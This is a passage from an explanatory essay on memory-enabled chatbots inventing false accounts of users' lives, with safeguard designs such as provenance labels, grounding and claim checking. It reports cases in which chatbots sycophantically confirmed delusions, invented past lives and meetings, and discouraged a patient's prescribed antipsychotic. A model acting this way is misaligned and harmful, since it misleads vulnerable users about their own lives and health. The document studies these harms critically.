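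This design needs much less deception than the mall method, because the consent form can warn that the story may contain mistakes. It still exposes people to false claims about themselves, so the researchers would have to correct each one afterwards. Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Unringing the bell*, describe the debriefing after the Irish mall study as successful, and Drouin and colleagues say it worked for the vast majority of participants. But in Clark and colleagues' experiment, people who learned that the actions were fake stopped believing in them but kept some of the mental images. The researchers should therefore give volunteers a written correction to keep, and should check their beliefs and recollections again some months later.

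If readers came to believe false motives but rejected false events, a chatbot would have more reason to label its explanations as invented than its scenes. If readers still rejected both after a month, letting people choose realistic fiction about themselves would be much safer.

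## People who were told invented stories about themselves

The invented phone call takes up one sentence of Helen's story, but in 2025 ChatGPT gave Micky Small, a screenwriter in southern California, an invented account of her entire existence and kept adding to it for two months. Journalists, lawyers and doctors have made her case and others like it public, but nobody controlled the conditions or measured what each person believed beforehand. The cases show how extensive such stories can become, but they are much weaker evidence about what caused the harm, and especially about whether the chatbot's memory contributed.

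### Micky Small's soulmate

Small was using ChatGPT to outline screenplays while she studied for a master's degree. In the spring of 2025, during ordinary writing work, it told her that it had been with her "through lifetimes" and was her scribe. Bond (2026) reported this for NPR, the American public radio network, in *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her*, using transcripts that Small shared.

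At first Small thought this was crazy. The chatbot, which now called itself Solara, then told her that she was 42,000 years old and lived in "spiral time", where past, present and future happen at once. It said that in 1949 she had owned a feminist bookshop with her soulmate, whom she had known in 87 earlier lives and would finally be with in this one. Small was soon talking to Solara for more than ten hours a day. She says she asked repeatedly whether any of it was real, and the chatbot never retracted its claims.

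The chatbot then told Small that the soulmate would be waiting on 27 April, just before sunset, on a bench at a nature preserve on the coast near Santa Barbara. She went to look at the place beforehand and found no bench. The chatbot said it had got the location slightly wrong and moved the meeting to a city beach a mile away. She dressed up and waited there in the cold until half an hour after sunset, but nobody came.

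Back in her car, Small asked ChatGPT what had happened. In its ordinary voice, it apologised if it had led her to expect something in real life and admitted that this wasn't true. Then it switched back to Solara, who said that the soulmate hadn't been ready. The chatbot later set another meeting, at a Los Angeles bookshop at 3:14 p.m. on 24 May. Small went, and again nobody came. She confronted the chatbot, which replied, "I didn't just break your heart once. I led you there twice," and this time she stopped believing it.

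Small couldn't check what the chatbot said about her past lives, but she could go to a beach and check whether anyone met her there. One failed meeting didn't end her belief, because the chatbot explained the failure and continued the story. Its brief apology was accurate but had no lasting effect on what it wrote.

Small insists that she never asked for role-play or for past lives, though she already believed in them. According to CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, the story began when she asked how long she and the chatbot had worked together, and it said it had been much longer. Her question, like Helen's request for a story, assumed that the chatbot knew their history. The story also drew on her hopes for a wife and a career in television. The chatbot promised her both a soulmate and a creative partner who would help her break into Hollywood. She now thinks it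 was reflecting what she wanted to hear and expanding on it.

She worked through the experience with her therapist and became a moderator of an online forum where hundreds of people affected by similar episodes support each other. She still uses chatbots, but forces them back into what she calls "assistant mode" when she feels drawn in.

OpenAI told NPR that it had trained its models to respond with care, and that a model released in October 2025 was better at detecting signs of mania, delusion and psychosis and at calming such conversations. It had also added reminders to take breaks. In February 2026 it retired GPT-4o, the model Small had used, which it had criticised as too sycophantic. These measures do not explain why the chatbot invented two appointments.

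Bond's article doesn't mention whether Small had ChatGPT's memory turned on. Solara lasted two months, so earlier material must have kept reaching the model, but it could have come from one very long conversation or from Small's own messages. It is easier to see in the transcripts that ChatGPT agreed with Small than that it used memory. The article mentions no earlier mental illness.

### The Michael Lines lawsuit

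Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian, is suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over what ChatGPT told him in early 2025. The account below is his side of the case, taken from Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), and no court has yet tested it.

Lines suffered a traumatic brain injury in an assault in 2013 and was diagnosed with bipolar disorder in 2024. By that autumn he had told ChatGPT about the diagnosis and his medication. In February 2025 he had a manic episode on a flight, which the airline diverted to Denver. On 1 March he told ChatGPT that he believed he was the "son of man", a title of Jesus, but also that he couldn't really bring himself to believe it and felt lost. GPT-4o allegedly suggested that he might have a spiritual calling. When he said he worried that he was "just in a crazy delusion", it allegedly told him that doubt was part of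 the journey.

The chatbot also allegedly gave his past a new meaning. When Lines described the episode on the plane, it called the flight "a sign, a summons". A few days later it was speaking to him as Jesus. On 22 March he objected that this was false and "GPT manipulation". According to the complaint, ChatGPT tried to prove that it was real by saying it remembered seeing him carve a word into something once. The complaint doesn't explain whether Lines had ever mentioned a carving, so ChatGPT may have used a true detail to support a false claim or made up a memory of him.

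In late March, Lines took an overdose. Emergency workers found him unconscious, and he spent almost two weeks in hospital. He alleges that ChatGPT, still speaking as a divine being, had encouraged him instead of telling him to get help.

On 8 April he asked ChatGPT to help him understand what had happened. It allegedly described him as a divine being, recalled earlier talk of a spiritual "unveiling", and told him he had survived because it had not let him go and because he mattered to his dead mother. The overdose, his survival and his mother's death were real, but the explanation was invented. Helen's rowing sentence also gave an invented explanation for real facts, though far less was at stake.

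Lines's lawyers argue that ChatGPT's memory, which was on by default, built up a "comprehensive psychiatric profile" that the system used to keep him engaged. But they don't specify what the system had stored. When ChatGPT referred to earlier conversations, it could have been using a saved memory or text from further up the same chat. The March exchanges took place before OpenAI added its background process in April 2025, so any memory it used then was the older kind, a list of short notes.

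The length of the conversations is a rival explanation. The complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that its safeguards work better in "common, short exchanges" than in long ones. Another is the chatbot's tendency to agree with the user, which appears often in the quoted replies. The lawyers cite OpenAI's statement that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but that statement concerned an update from late April, weeks after the worst exchanges.

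The case also suggests a drawback to having chatbots remember less. The lawyers argue that the information ChatGPT had about Lines's illness should have triggered its safety systems. A chatbot with no record of his diagnosis would have had less basis for treating his talk of being Jesus as a symptom.

OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking, said it was reviewing the filing, and pointed to its work training ChatGPT to recognise distress. Brinsa writes in *Personalization Gave a Delusion Somewhere to Grow* that, as of mid-September, the company had not answered the specific allegations.

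*Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, the case page from his lawyers at Tech Justice Law, gives the filing date as 1 July 2026 and lists no ruling. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that one San Francisco judge was handling 33 coordinated suits against the company at the start of December, but doesn't mention whether Lines's is among them. OpenAI argues in those cases that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which would protect it from the stricter standards of product liability law. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that the litigation could last for years.

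Other plaintiffs make similar allegations. Futurism's *Reality Break* describes the case of a man named Jacquez, who told ChatGPT that he had seen the Virgin Mary while sleep-deprived in hospital. ChatGPT allegedly replied that she had come because he was "chosen". Fortune (2025) reports a suit by the heirs of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself. The heirs allege that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her.

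Such claims have continued, including about conversations alleged to have taken place after OpenAI retired GPT-4o. The father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy who died by suicide in April 2026, told KQED that ChatGPT had made his son believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*). If he is right, the chatbot did harm through a judgment about the boy's character, which no record of his life could have disproved.

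### A transcript from a hospital patient

Doctors can see things that a lawsuit may leave out, such as drug use and how a patient responds to treatment. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department in England with no psychiatric history. A week earlier he had taken psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event. He had slept about five hours in six nights and believed that his brain had been perfected and that scientists should study it.

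A patient gave his doctors a transcript of his conversation with GPT-4o. When he asked whether he had "completed life", it told him he had completed "Level 1 of Enlightenment". When he asked why he was in hospital, it said his "inner awakening" could look like mania to people who lacked the full context. These answers misled him about his situation when accuracy mattered most. GPT-4o also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, an antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed, and he cited its advice when he refused the drug.

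The chatbot did not agree with everything he said. It told him to sleep, not to leave his job without a plan, and not to publish an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. When he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, it said he had, but only in the sense that his perception had changed.

The doctors detained him for assessment, gave him olanzapine, which he now accepted, and helped him with sleep. His care plan included the words "no ChatGPT". He improved over two weeks and later completed a six-week voluntary stay at a private hospital. The treatment, rest, time away from drugs and ban on ChatGPT overlapped, so we can't tell from his recovery how much the ban contributed. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs he had taken the more likely cause of his illness and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative.

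They found no sign in the transcript that he had asked for such supportive replies. He might have asked in another chat that they couldn't see, and they don't report whether a memory feature could have carried the request over. The patient later tried the same prompt in another language model, which suggested that he speak to a doctor. The comparison is useful, but a single prompt can't reproduce the long exchange that came before it in the original chat.

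In a similar American case, a 26-year-old woman came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, a review of the evidence by Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), reports that the chatbot encouraged the belief and told her she wasn't crazy. She had no history of psychotic illness, but she had been sleeping badly and taking prescribed stimulants. Again, memory is only one of several things that might have contributed.

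### How a belief comes back as evidence

A chatbot can strengthen a delusion it didn't invent. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) propose that the user and the chatbot reinforce each other. *Folie à deux* is the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and strengthen in each other. The researchers use the term as a comparison and don't claim that a chatbot holds beliefs.

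The loop starts when a user expresses a belief, for instance that colleagues are plotting against them. The message becomes part of the context, and the model writes a reply that fits it, perhaps adding a motive for the plot. The user takes this as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider, although the model based it on their own message. They then write with more certainty and include the new motive, which gives the model more to elaborate. Lines's alleged exchange with ChatGPT about American Express follows this pattern. He told ChatGPT that the company had recorded his call. It replied that such recording was routine, but then suggested that institutions might be reacting to something divine in him and told him to watch for patterns.

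A simplified model shows why both sides matter. Let uₜ be the strength of the user's belief at turn t, and suppose the chatbot's reply expresses that belief with strength duₜ. If a is the share of the belief that would last until the next turn anyway, and b is how far a reply moves the user, then

uₜ₊₁ = auₜ + b(duₜ) = (a + bd)uₜ

The belief grows when a + bd is greater than 1. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, it grows by 14% a turn if the chatbot echoes most of it (d = 0.8) and fades by 4% a turn if the chatbot echoes little of it (d = 0.2). The same chatbot could therefore be harmless to one person but dangerous to someone who is easier to persuade or slower to let go of an idea. Dohnány and colleagues expect more risk for people with psychosis, who tend to form confident beliefs from little evidence, and for isolated people, who have fewer others to check their ideas with.

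Memory could keep the loop going between conversations. A chatbot without memory starts a new chat with none of the earlier elaborations unless the user repeats them, whereas one with memory may start with a note that the user has been investigating a plot at work. This is a plausible addition to the theory, but the researchers' simulation didn't test it.

Researchers simulated 300 ten-turn conversations, with one copy of GPT-4o-mini playing a user and another playing the chatbot. The simulated users started with different levels of paranoia and discussed a worrying social event at work. The researchers instructed the chatbot to adopt one of six personas, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. They found strong evidence that paranoia in either the user or the chatbot increased paranoia in the other.

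The influence on the chatbot is the more informative result, because a real chatbot also responds to text. The influence on the user shows only how a language model behaves when told to act like a worried employee, and the researchers accept that such simulations reveal little about human thinking. They wrote the personas to represent habits that a chatbot might develop over a long exchange, so the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary chatbot would develop those habits. Ten turns is also far less conversation than Small's ten hours a day.

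### The case for doubting the chatbot's role

Lines had bipolar disorder, which could explain much of this without the chatbot being to blame. He had already had a manic episode on a plane before the exchanges in which ChatGPT allegedly confirmed that he was divine. His lawyers cite research finding religious delusions in about 15% to 33% of manic episodes. They use it to argue that OpenAI should have foreseen the danger, but it also suggests that he might have developed such a delusion without a chatbot. The lawyers reply that he had never had an episode this intense before.

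Olisaeloka and colleagues think it equally plausible that the illness comes first and leads to heavy chatbot use, which then makes the illness worse. People who are becoming manic sleep less, talk more and look for significance everywhere, and a chatbot is available all night. In that case, heavy use would be partly a symptom, and one would expect the log to be full of delusional conversation.

But a chatbot can still worsen an illness it didn't cause. The English patient gave the chatbot's advice as a reason for refusing a prescribed drug, so the chatbot affected his treatment even if the drugs he took caused his psychosis. The chatbot's effect is clearer in Small's trips to the beach and the bookshop, because it supplied the places and times. There is therefore much better evidence that chatbots can influence what a person does during such an episode than that they cause the illness.

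According to Tech Justice Law, California law bars companies from arguing in their defence that an AI caused harm autonomously. That stops OpenAI from blaming its own model, but it doesn't settle whether the model or the illness caused Lines's injuries.

### How common this is

The largest figures come from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people. The figure of 800,000 in Lines's complaint is an arithmetic error. OpenAI also found explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent among 0.15% of weekly users, or 1.2 million people.

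These figures count people who show signs of a crisis, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. According to the complaint, about 3% of American adults have bipolar disorder. If the share among ChatGPT's users were similar, about 24 million of them would have the condition, and hundreds of thousands might be unwell in any given week regardless of what the chatbot wrote.

The estimates depend on automated analysis too, and small error rates matter when the condition is rare. If the software wrongly flagged one unaffected user in 5,000, it would add about 160,000 people to the total. It could also miss people. A program searching for psychosis might have classified Small's talk of a soulmate as romance or fiction.

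In the complaint, Lines's lawyers also draw an unsupported conclusion from another OpenAI figure. In OpenAI's automated tests, a model newer than the one Lines used behaved as intended in only 27% of challenging mental health conversations. The lawyers infer that GPT-4o was probably failing in about 73% of critical interactions. But the tests consisted of difficult conversations, so they can't be used to estimate how often a model fails across all conversations with people who are unwell.

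Clinical records give a smaller but firmer count. A Danish review of psychiatric notes, which Olisaeloka and colleagues describe, identified 38 patients with harmful effects of chatbot use, most often delusions, suicidality and self-harm. The true number could be higher, because doctors record chatbot use only if they ask about it or the patient brings it up. However, a doctor who notes that a chatbot made things worse is making a judgment about cause, which could be wrong.

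None of these sources includes a count of people who were told false stories about their own lives. Most of these people probably never reach a hospital or a court, and some may still believe what they were told.

### Records that would show what memory added

For cases like Small's and Lines's, the most useful record would be the full context behind each reply. A transcript shows what appeared on the screen, but not which memories the system had given the model. Investigators would need the saved memories with their dates, the memory settings, where each chat began and ended, and the model version. They could then see whether the carving that ChatGPT "remembered" came from Lines, came from a stored note or was invented.

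With these records, OpenAI or a court-appointed expert could run the same messages through the same model again under different conditions. Raters who didn't know the condition would judge whether each reply supported the false belief. If A is the share of replies that did, then

effect of memory = A(memory, new chat) − A(no memory, new chat)

effect of a long chat = A(no memory, long chat) − A(no memory, new chat)

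Adding replies with both memory and a long chat would show whether the two make each other worse. The test would need many replies to each message, because the model's output varies. Outsiders can't run it alone, since they don't have the old model or its hidden context.

Such a test would measure what the chatbot writes, not what people come to believe. To measure effects on people, OpenAI could choose new users at random to start with memory off, let them turn it on if they wished, and compare signs of crisis between the two groups. For a usual standard of evidence (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level), each group would need roughly

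n = 16p(1 − p) / δ²

users, where p is the usual rate and δ is the difference to detect. If memory raised the weekly rate of possible psychosis or mania from 0.07% to 0.077%, each group would need about 2.3 million people. OpenAI has enough users for that, but no hospital does. Doctors could still help by recording whether a patient's chatbot had memory turned on and, with the patient's consent, reading what it had stored.

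## Which safeguards would prevent the harm

Developers can change how a chatbot writes about its user before trials like these are run. Researchers and companies have proposed or built a safeguard for nearly every point at which Helen's story went wrong. The system described here is a design that combines these safeguards. Nobody appears to have tested them together, and some have much better evidence than others. Suppose Helen uses this system for a year and then, as before, asks for "the story of my year".

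### Before a memory exists

Helen could protect herself by changing how she asks before the system saves anything. Dash and colleagues, who studied real ChatGPT memories, built a tool called Attribution Shield. It predicts what ChatGPT might save from a message, warns the user if the memory would be sensitive, and suggests a less personal wording. In one of their training examples, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

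They tested the rewording on about 36 messages that had led ChatGPT to save a memory. One version of the tool used a model trained on examples, and another used a model with examples in its prompt. GPT-4o rated 94.4% of the trained version's rewordings as less revealing than the originals, and 100% of those from the prompted version. Two of the researchers thought ChatGPT's answers stayed useful in 87% of cases with the trained version and 91% with the prompted one. Predicting a memory took 130 to 390 milliseconds per message, a delay few users would notice.

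These tests compared wordings but didn't check whether ChatGPT would save less. Even an impersonal question can produce a memory. One user in the study asked what Schopenhauer meant by a sentence about "the subject", and ChatGPT saved a note that the user was exploring the philosopher's concept. Rewording also wouldn't have helped with the propranolol, because Helen wants reminders, which require the chatbot to store the fact that the prescription is hers. An impersonal question about cannabis hides the fact that someone is struggling, and a chatbot may need that information.

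### Labelling each memory

Helen therefore tells the system about the drug. The system saves the memory with a provenance label, which shows where the information came from. In the MirageBench paper, Sun and colleagues recommend labeling each item as stated, inferred with a link to the evidence, or generated without evidence, and treating any inference that lacks a link as a hypothesis.

| Memory | Label | Link |
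|---|---|---|
| Joined a rowing club in January | Stated | Helen's message about the club |
| Takes propranolol and wants refill reminders | Stated | Helen's request for reminders |
| Has anxiety | Inferred | The name of the drug |
| Paul drove down one night in June | No known source | None |

The system can state the rowing and the prescription as facts. It has to ask Helen about the anxiety before relying on it, and it can't use Paul's drive at all, so the invented visit stays out of his birthday card. If Helen had once asked for a story in which Paul drove down, the memory would need another label to mark it as fiction.

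The system has to record who said what. Paul's visit counts as stated by Helen if she types "yes" when the chatbot asks whether he visited, and the label should link to both messages. It doesn't count if the chatbot mentions the visit and she just doesn't object. Summaries are harder to label because they can combine stated facts with inferences. For example, "Has taken up rowing while recovering from a divorce" joins two stated facts with an inferred connection, which needs its own label.

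The evidence for labels is indirect, since Sun and colleagues tested no fixes. Renze's audit of the book ChatGPT wrote about her life shows how recording sources can help. It had a column for the source of each verdict, and 114 of the 366 rows listed no independent source, so an editor could see at once which stories lacked one. Labels take up little space, but the system has to keep the messages they link to. A model also has to assign the labels and will sometimes get them wrong, for example when a user pastes in somebody else's job advertisement.

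### Selecting the memories

When Helen asks for her story, the system chooses which memories to give the model. If it stored the propranolol with a note that the memory is for refill reminders, it can leave the drug out of a story request, so the model can't guess at a diagnosis from it.

This step is meant to catch what Google calls "tunnel vision". In Venkatachary's examples, Gemini plans a trip to Australia around coffee shops because the user likes them, or responds as if someone with a marathon coming up wants running socks. The *PersistBench* results described earlier suggest leaving the choice to a second model rather than a strict similarity filter.

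Users can do some of this themselves. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, each project in Claude, a folder of related chats, has a separate memory. Helen could keep her health questions in one project and ask for her story outside it, but she would have to think of this months in advance. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* (2026), users also can't keep memory on in Claude's chats while stopping Cowork, its tool for longer tasks, from using it.

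### Asking what Helen wants

The system now asks, "Should I use only what you've told me, or make some of it up? Who will read it, and should I leave anything out?" Helen replies that she wants only what happened, and that she may read it aloud at the rowing club's Christmas dinner.

From her answer, the system learns about the audience and whether to include fiction, which it could not have determined from stored data. Nobody has measured how much such a question reduces unwanted invention, though the gap between lists and letters in MirageBench is a reason to expect some effect. Because the question adds a message to the conversation, the system should ask it only when someone wants an account of their own life.

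### Writing from the record

The next safeguard is grounding. The system gives the model Helen's original messages about the rowing club, the divorce, her job and Paul, and instructs it to use only those messages and to say when they don't contain the answer. It uses the original messages because a short saved memory may omit the reason for something or contain a false one.

Renze repeated her experiment with excerpts from her records, and the results give this step only modest support. The original book also shows that a good record doesn't help if the writing model never receives it. Renze maintains a curated knowledge base for her "digital twin", a program built to represent her professionally, but the software that drafted the book didn't have it.

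A chatbot can miss relevant facts even when it has plenty of material about a user. Venkatachary writes that a user's emails and photos often exceed what Gemini can read at once by orders of magnitude, so Google's software has to select and condense a small part. If someone asks for a summary of last month's activities, Gemini may have information about only a fraction of them. ChatGPT's recall is also incomplete, though it is improving. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports OpenAI's own figures, in which factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026 and long-term accuracy rose from 52.2% to 75.1%. These figures don't measure how often ChatGPT invents things.

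Real documents can also mislead. Google found that Gemini often treats a record of a transaction as proof that something happened. In Google's examples, Gemini concludes from a confirmation email that the user attended an event they had cancelled, and from a receipt for heavy metal tickets that the user loves the music, when the tickets were a birthday present for a brother. A grounded system should therefore write "you booked a train to Leeds", not "you visited Leeds".

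Grounding makes replies slower and more expensive, because the model has more to read. It also doesn't guarantee obedience. Suppose that the model still produces this draft:

> Your divorce became final in March. You joined a rowing club. You worked nights all summer, and Paul was always there when you needed him.

### Checking each claim

A checker splits the draft into claims and looks for a message that supports each one. The claims about the divorce and the rowing club pass. The claim about night shifts fails because Helen has said only that she is a dispatcher, and the claim about Paul also fails.

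It would be cheapest to have the same model check its own draft. Sun and colleagues tested how well models do this, using a measure called AUROC. For each model, they divided the replies into a better and a worse half, according to how much over-inference an outside judge had found. If s is the share of unsupported claims that the model finds in its own reply, then

AUROC = P(s_worse > s_better) + ½P(s_worse = s_better)

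for one reply picked at random from each half. A model that guessed would score 0.5 and a perfect one would score 1. The scores ranged from 0.58 for Qwen3-8B, little better than a coin toss, to 0.83 for Qwen3.6-plus. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.80.

The scores compare whole replies, although the paper describes this as a model ranking its own claims. A model with a score of 0.83 would pick the worse of two such stories about five times out of six, but that doesn't show it could find the sentence to cut. The models and the judge also divided the replies into claims differently. GPT-5.5 found an average of about 34 claims in each of its replies, while the judge found 12. Self-checking could therefore help the system choose the best of several drafts, but the system would need another way to decide which claims to keep.

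An outside checker is a different model, or a fresh copy of the one that wrote the draft, that is given only the draft and the record. MirageBench used such a checker as its judge, and the judge's decisions closely matched a human's. In Renze's repeat experiment, by contrast, the agent that generated the new entries also rated them at first, with information about which method had produced each one. Renze discarded those ratings and had independent raters start again. The overall conclusions didn't change, but the two sets of labels matched for only 74.4% of entries. Part of that gap is ordinary disagreement, since independent raters in her study also differed a good deal.

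Outside checking costs another model call, and if a different company runs the checker, that company sees Helen's messages too.

### What a good checker still misses

A checker can catch most unsupported claims and still let one into most stories. As an illustration, take a story with 20 claims about the user. Suppose that 41.6% of them are unsupported, which was the average rate in MirageBench, and that the checker catches 90% of those. The average number left in the story is

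20 × 0.416 × 0.10 ≈ 0.83

If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one remains is

1 − (1 − 0.0416)²⁰ ≈ 57%

To get that chance down to 5%, the checker would have to catch about 99.4% of the unsupported claims. Reducing the number of unsupported claims that reach the checker is easier. If grounding had already cut the unsupported share to 5%, a checker that catches 90% of them would leave an average of 0.1 per story, and about one story in ten would contain an error.

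These numbers depend on the assumptions. The models in MirageBench had only three facts about each user, so a system with better records might start from a lower rate. Errors probably aren't independent either. A checker that accepts Paul's drive from Leeds may also accept his arrival. Fewer stories would then contain an error, but the affected ones would contain several. An unsupported claim may also turn out to be true, or be too trivial to hurt anyone.

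The checker will also reject some supported claims. If it rejected 5% of them, Helen would lose an average of about 0.6 true statements from each story of this length.

The system then has to handle the claims that fail. In Renze's project, when no record supported the story in a day's entry, the project would first search her other writing for a true story to use instead. If it found none, the editor would remove the scene and keep the reflection, which Renze calls lesson-only rewriting. She hasn't measured how readers respond to the rewritten entries.

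This suits a gift book, because a thought about patience doesn't need an anecdote. It would not suit Helen's original story, because removing the car park scene would leave the lesson that she had stopped waiting for someone to choose her, which is as unsupported as the scene. Her system should delete both, or ask her what the year taught her.

### True sentences that tell a false story

After the claim check, Helen's draft reads "Your divorce became final in March. You joined a rowing club." Both sentences are true, and each is supported by a message. Together they suggest that she joined after the divorce, and perhaps because of it, but she had joined two months earlier.

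The system therefore has to check how the facts fit together. The order of events is easier to check than their causes. A story with n events has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to compare, or 190 for 20 events, and ordinary software can compare them instantly if the events have dates. For causes, the system could write "so", "because" or "to get through it" only when Helen gave that reason herself.

Readers also infer causes that nobody wrote down. With the dates in the right order, the draft becomes "In January you joined a rowing club. In March your divorce became final." A suspicious reader might infer that something at the club led to the divorce. No rule about single words will prevent that, so a second model should read the finished story, list what it implies about order, causes and people, and compare the list with the record.

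Renze audited the central scene of each entry rather than every sentence, to assess "the memory a reader would take away". An entry could fail even if some of its sentences were true. Nobody has tested whether a model can reliably list what a story implies, and checking those implications adds another model call.

### Deciding whether the story is fit to read

Helen has said she may read the story to the rowing club. The fitness check compares the draft with her answers and covers whether she wanted each subject, whether the wording judges her or assumes a mood, and who will hear it. The chatbot then removes the mention of the divorce and tells her it has left out some private matters, so that she can ask for them back.

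Checking whether a story about a user is suitable for that user would have prevented the kind of exposure people suffered when they posted Facebook's albums without looking through them. This step has the weakest evidence of all the steps, because nobody has tested a system that does it. Fang and colleagues found that adding a user profile made many models worse at a test of emotional understanding, which is a reason to base the check on what Helen has asked for and not on a guess about her state of mind.

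Chatbots may also have trouble judging intermediate levels of risk. HealthDay reports that researchers at the RAND think tank asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Clinicians had sorted the questions into five levels of risk. None of the chatbots directly answered the most dangerous questions, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the safest, but the chatbots didn't meaningfully distinguish the levels in between. Those models are now old, and a question about suicide is very different from a story about someone's year. But most decisions about Helen's story would also fall in the middle, since a mention of her divorce is neither plainly safe nor plainly dangerous.

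If her recent messages suggested a crisis, the system should stop the story and respond to the crisis. Olisaeloka and colleagues propose that chatbots also detect unusually intensive use, suggest breaks and sleep, and connect people quickly with human help. They didn't test these measures. A prompt to take a break would have interrupted the story for someone like Micky Small, but it wouldn't have corrected it.

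This step can protect people more than they want. Helen may have told everyone at the club about the divorce months ago and want a joke about it in her speech.

### Showing the sources

The finished reply is short:

> You told me you joined a rowing club in January. I've left out some private matters because you may read this aloud. I don't know what else happened this year. What would you like to add?

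This reply is accurate but rather dull. Many users would prefer the version with the tears and the drive from Leeds, and a company whose chatbot wrote like this might lose some of them to a competitor. The reply also leaves Helen to fill in much of what happened in June, because only she knows it.

The words "you told me" show the source of a detail in the text itself, but products usually put this information outside the text. ChatGPT may list sources under a reply, such as a past chat, a saved memory or an email. OpenAI warns that the list may omit factors that shaped the reply, and that it disappears when a user shares the conversation through a link. If Helen sent her story to Paul that way, he couldn't see which parts came from her. Gemini shows "Your saved info" under some replies, but Google says in *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* that the label sometimes appears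 by mistake.

A label in the sentence itself survives copying and sharing, but a long story with "you told me" in every line would be tiresome. The system could mark only guesses and inventions, and let Helen tap any other sentence to see the message it came from. No experiment has yet shown that either kind of label stops people from coming to believe false claims about themselves.

### Correcting and deleting

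Suppose Helen looks through the memories a chatbot has saved about her and finds "has anxiety". She tells the chatbot that she takes propranolol for migraine. The chatbot should save her statement, delete the guess, and give what she says priority over anything a model infers later.

Renze's project used a rule like this. When only she could settle a question, such as whether a car accident had happened when she was 13 or as an adult, she wrote a ruling that overrode every other verdict and applied to all later edits. She needed only four rulings for 366 entries, though most of the other entries had already failed for lack of support.

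Existing products are less dependable. Venkatachary admits that Gemini sometimes overlooks corrections. In his example, a user says that they don't usually eat steak, and a week later Gemini suggests a steakhouse. To remove a saved memory from ChatGPT completely, a user has to delete the memory, the chat where they first shared the information, and any copies in the memory summary, files or connected apps. Helen would also have to delete the chat containing the false story. OpenAI may keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days.

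Anthropic says that in Claude's new memory system, memories from a deleted conversation remain until the user deletes them separately. This adds a step compared with the older system, which some business customers still have, where deleting a conversation also removes it from Claude's summary of the user.

Correction can't replace the earlier checks, because it depends on Helen noticing the error, and she may not notice an invented reason for her rowing.

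### What ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude offer

None of the three companies describes a system with all these steps, but each offers some of them.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive memories | Trained not to save health details unless asked | Aims not to make unprompted assumptions about health | Leaves out health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user opts in |
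| Chats without memory | Temporary chats, with or without existing memories | Temporary chats, or a new version of a reply without personalisation | Incognito chats |
| Showing what a reply used | List of sources | Label or explanation | Citations to past chats |
| Signs of distress | Detection of risk that builds up over time, and an optional alert to a trusted person | Not covered in the launch material for Personal Intelligence | Crisis resources within the chat |

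Claude has the strictest default for sensitive memories. The first time it declines to save one, it shows a notice offering to turn such memories on. If the user agrees, it shows another notice each time it saves one. It never saves some information, including criminal history and immigration status, even on request. One drawback is that a single setting covers every sensitive subject, so for Claude to remember her prescription for the refill reminder, Helen would also have to let it remember her religion and politics. ChatGPT would save the prescription because she asked, but without another safeguard, it could still appear in her story.

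These are stated policies, and practice can differ. For example, Dash and colleagues found health information in ChatGPT's memories. There seems to be no comparable study of Claude or Gemini.

Chats without memory need some care. In ChatGPT, users have to decide before a temporary chat starts whether it may draw on existing memories, and they can't change this later. If they save the chat, it becomes an ordinary one and may contribute to memory. Claude's incognito chats stay out of its memory, but Anthropic keeps them for 30 days by default, according to its *Use incognito chats*. Google lets Gemini users regenerate a reply without personalisation, but by then they have already read the personalised version. If Helen made her request in a chat without memory, the model wouldn't have the real facts and would have to ask about her year or make one up.

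OpenAI and Anthropic have published more about distress. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates meant to detect risk that emerges gradually. The company reports gains of 39% to 52% for GPT-5.5 Instant in tests where the warning signs were spread over several conversations. OpenAI deliberately chooses difficult cases for these tests, so the figures don't describe ordinary use. It has also introduced an optional alert for adults, described in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). The user names a friend, relative or carer, whom OpenAI may notify if its software and trained reviewers detect signs that the user may be in danger.

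Anthropic reported in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm. But a single clear message is the easy case. Small and Michael Lines received replies that built up over weeks, and much of what they read was about destiny, not suicide.

Outside testers have looked at accounts for teenagers. Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested Claude with its memory on and off. It found that Claude offered crisis help when testers signalled self-harm, and kept doing so when they tried to change the subject. In a separate and much harsher review of Gemini's version for teenagers, it found that Gemini regularly missed warning signs of mental health problems, especially in longer conversations. The two reviews are not a direct comparison of the products. Neither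 the reviews nor the companies' results show how a chatbot behaves when it writes the story of a user's life.

### Where the four views agree and conflict

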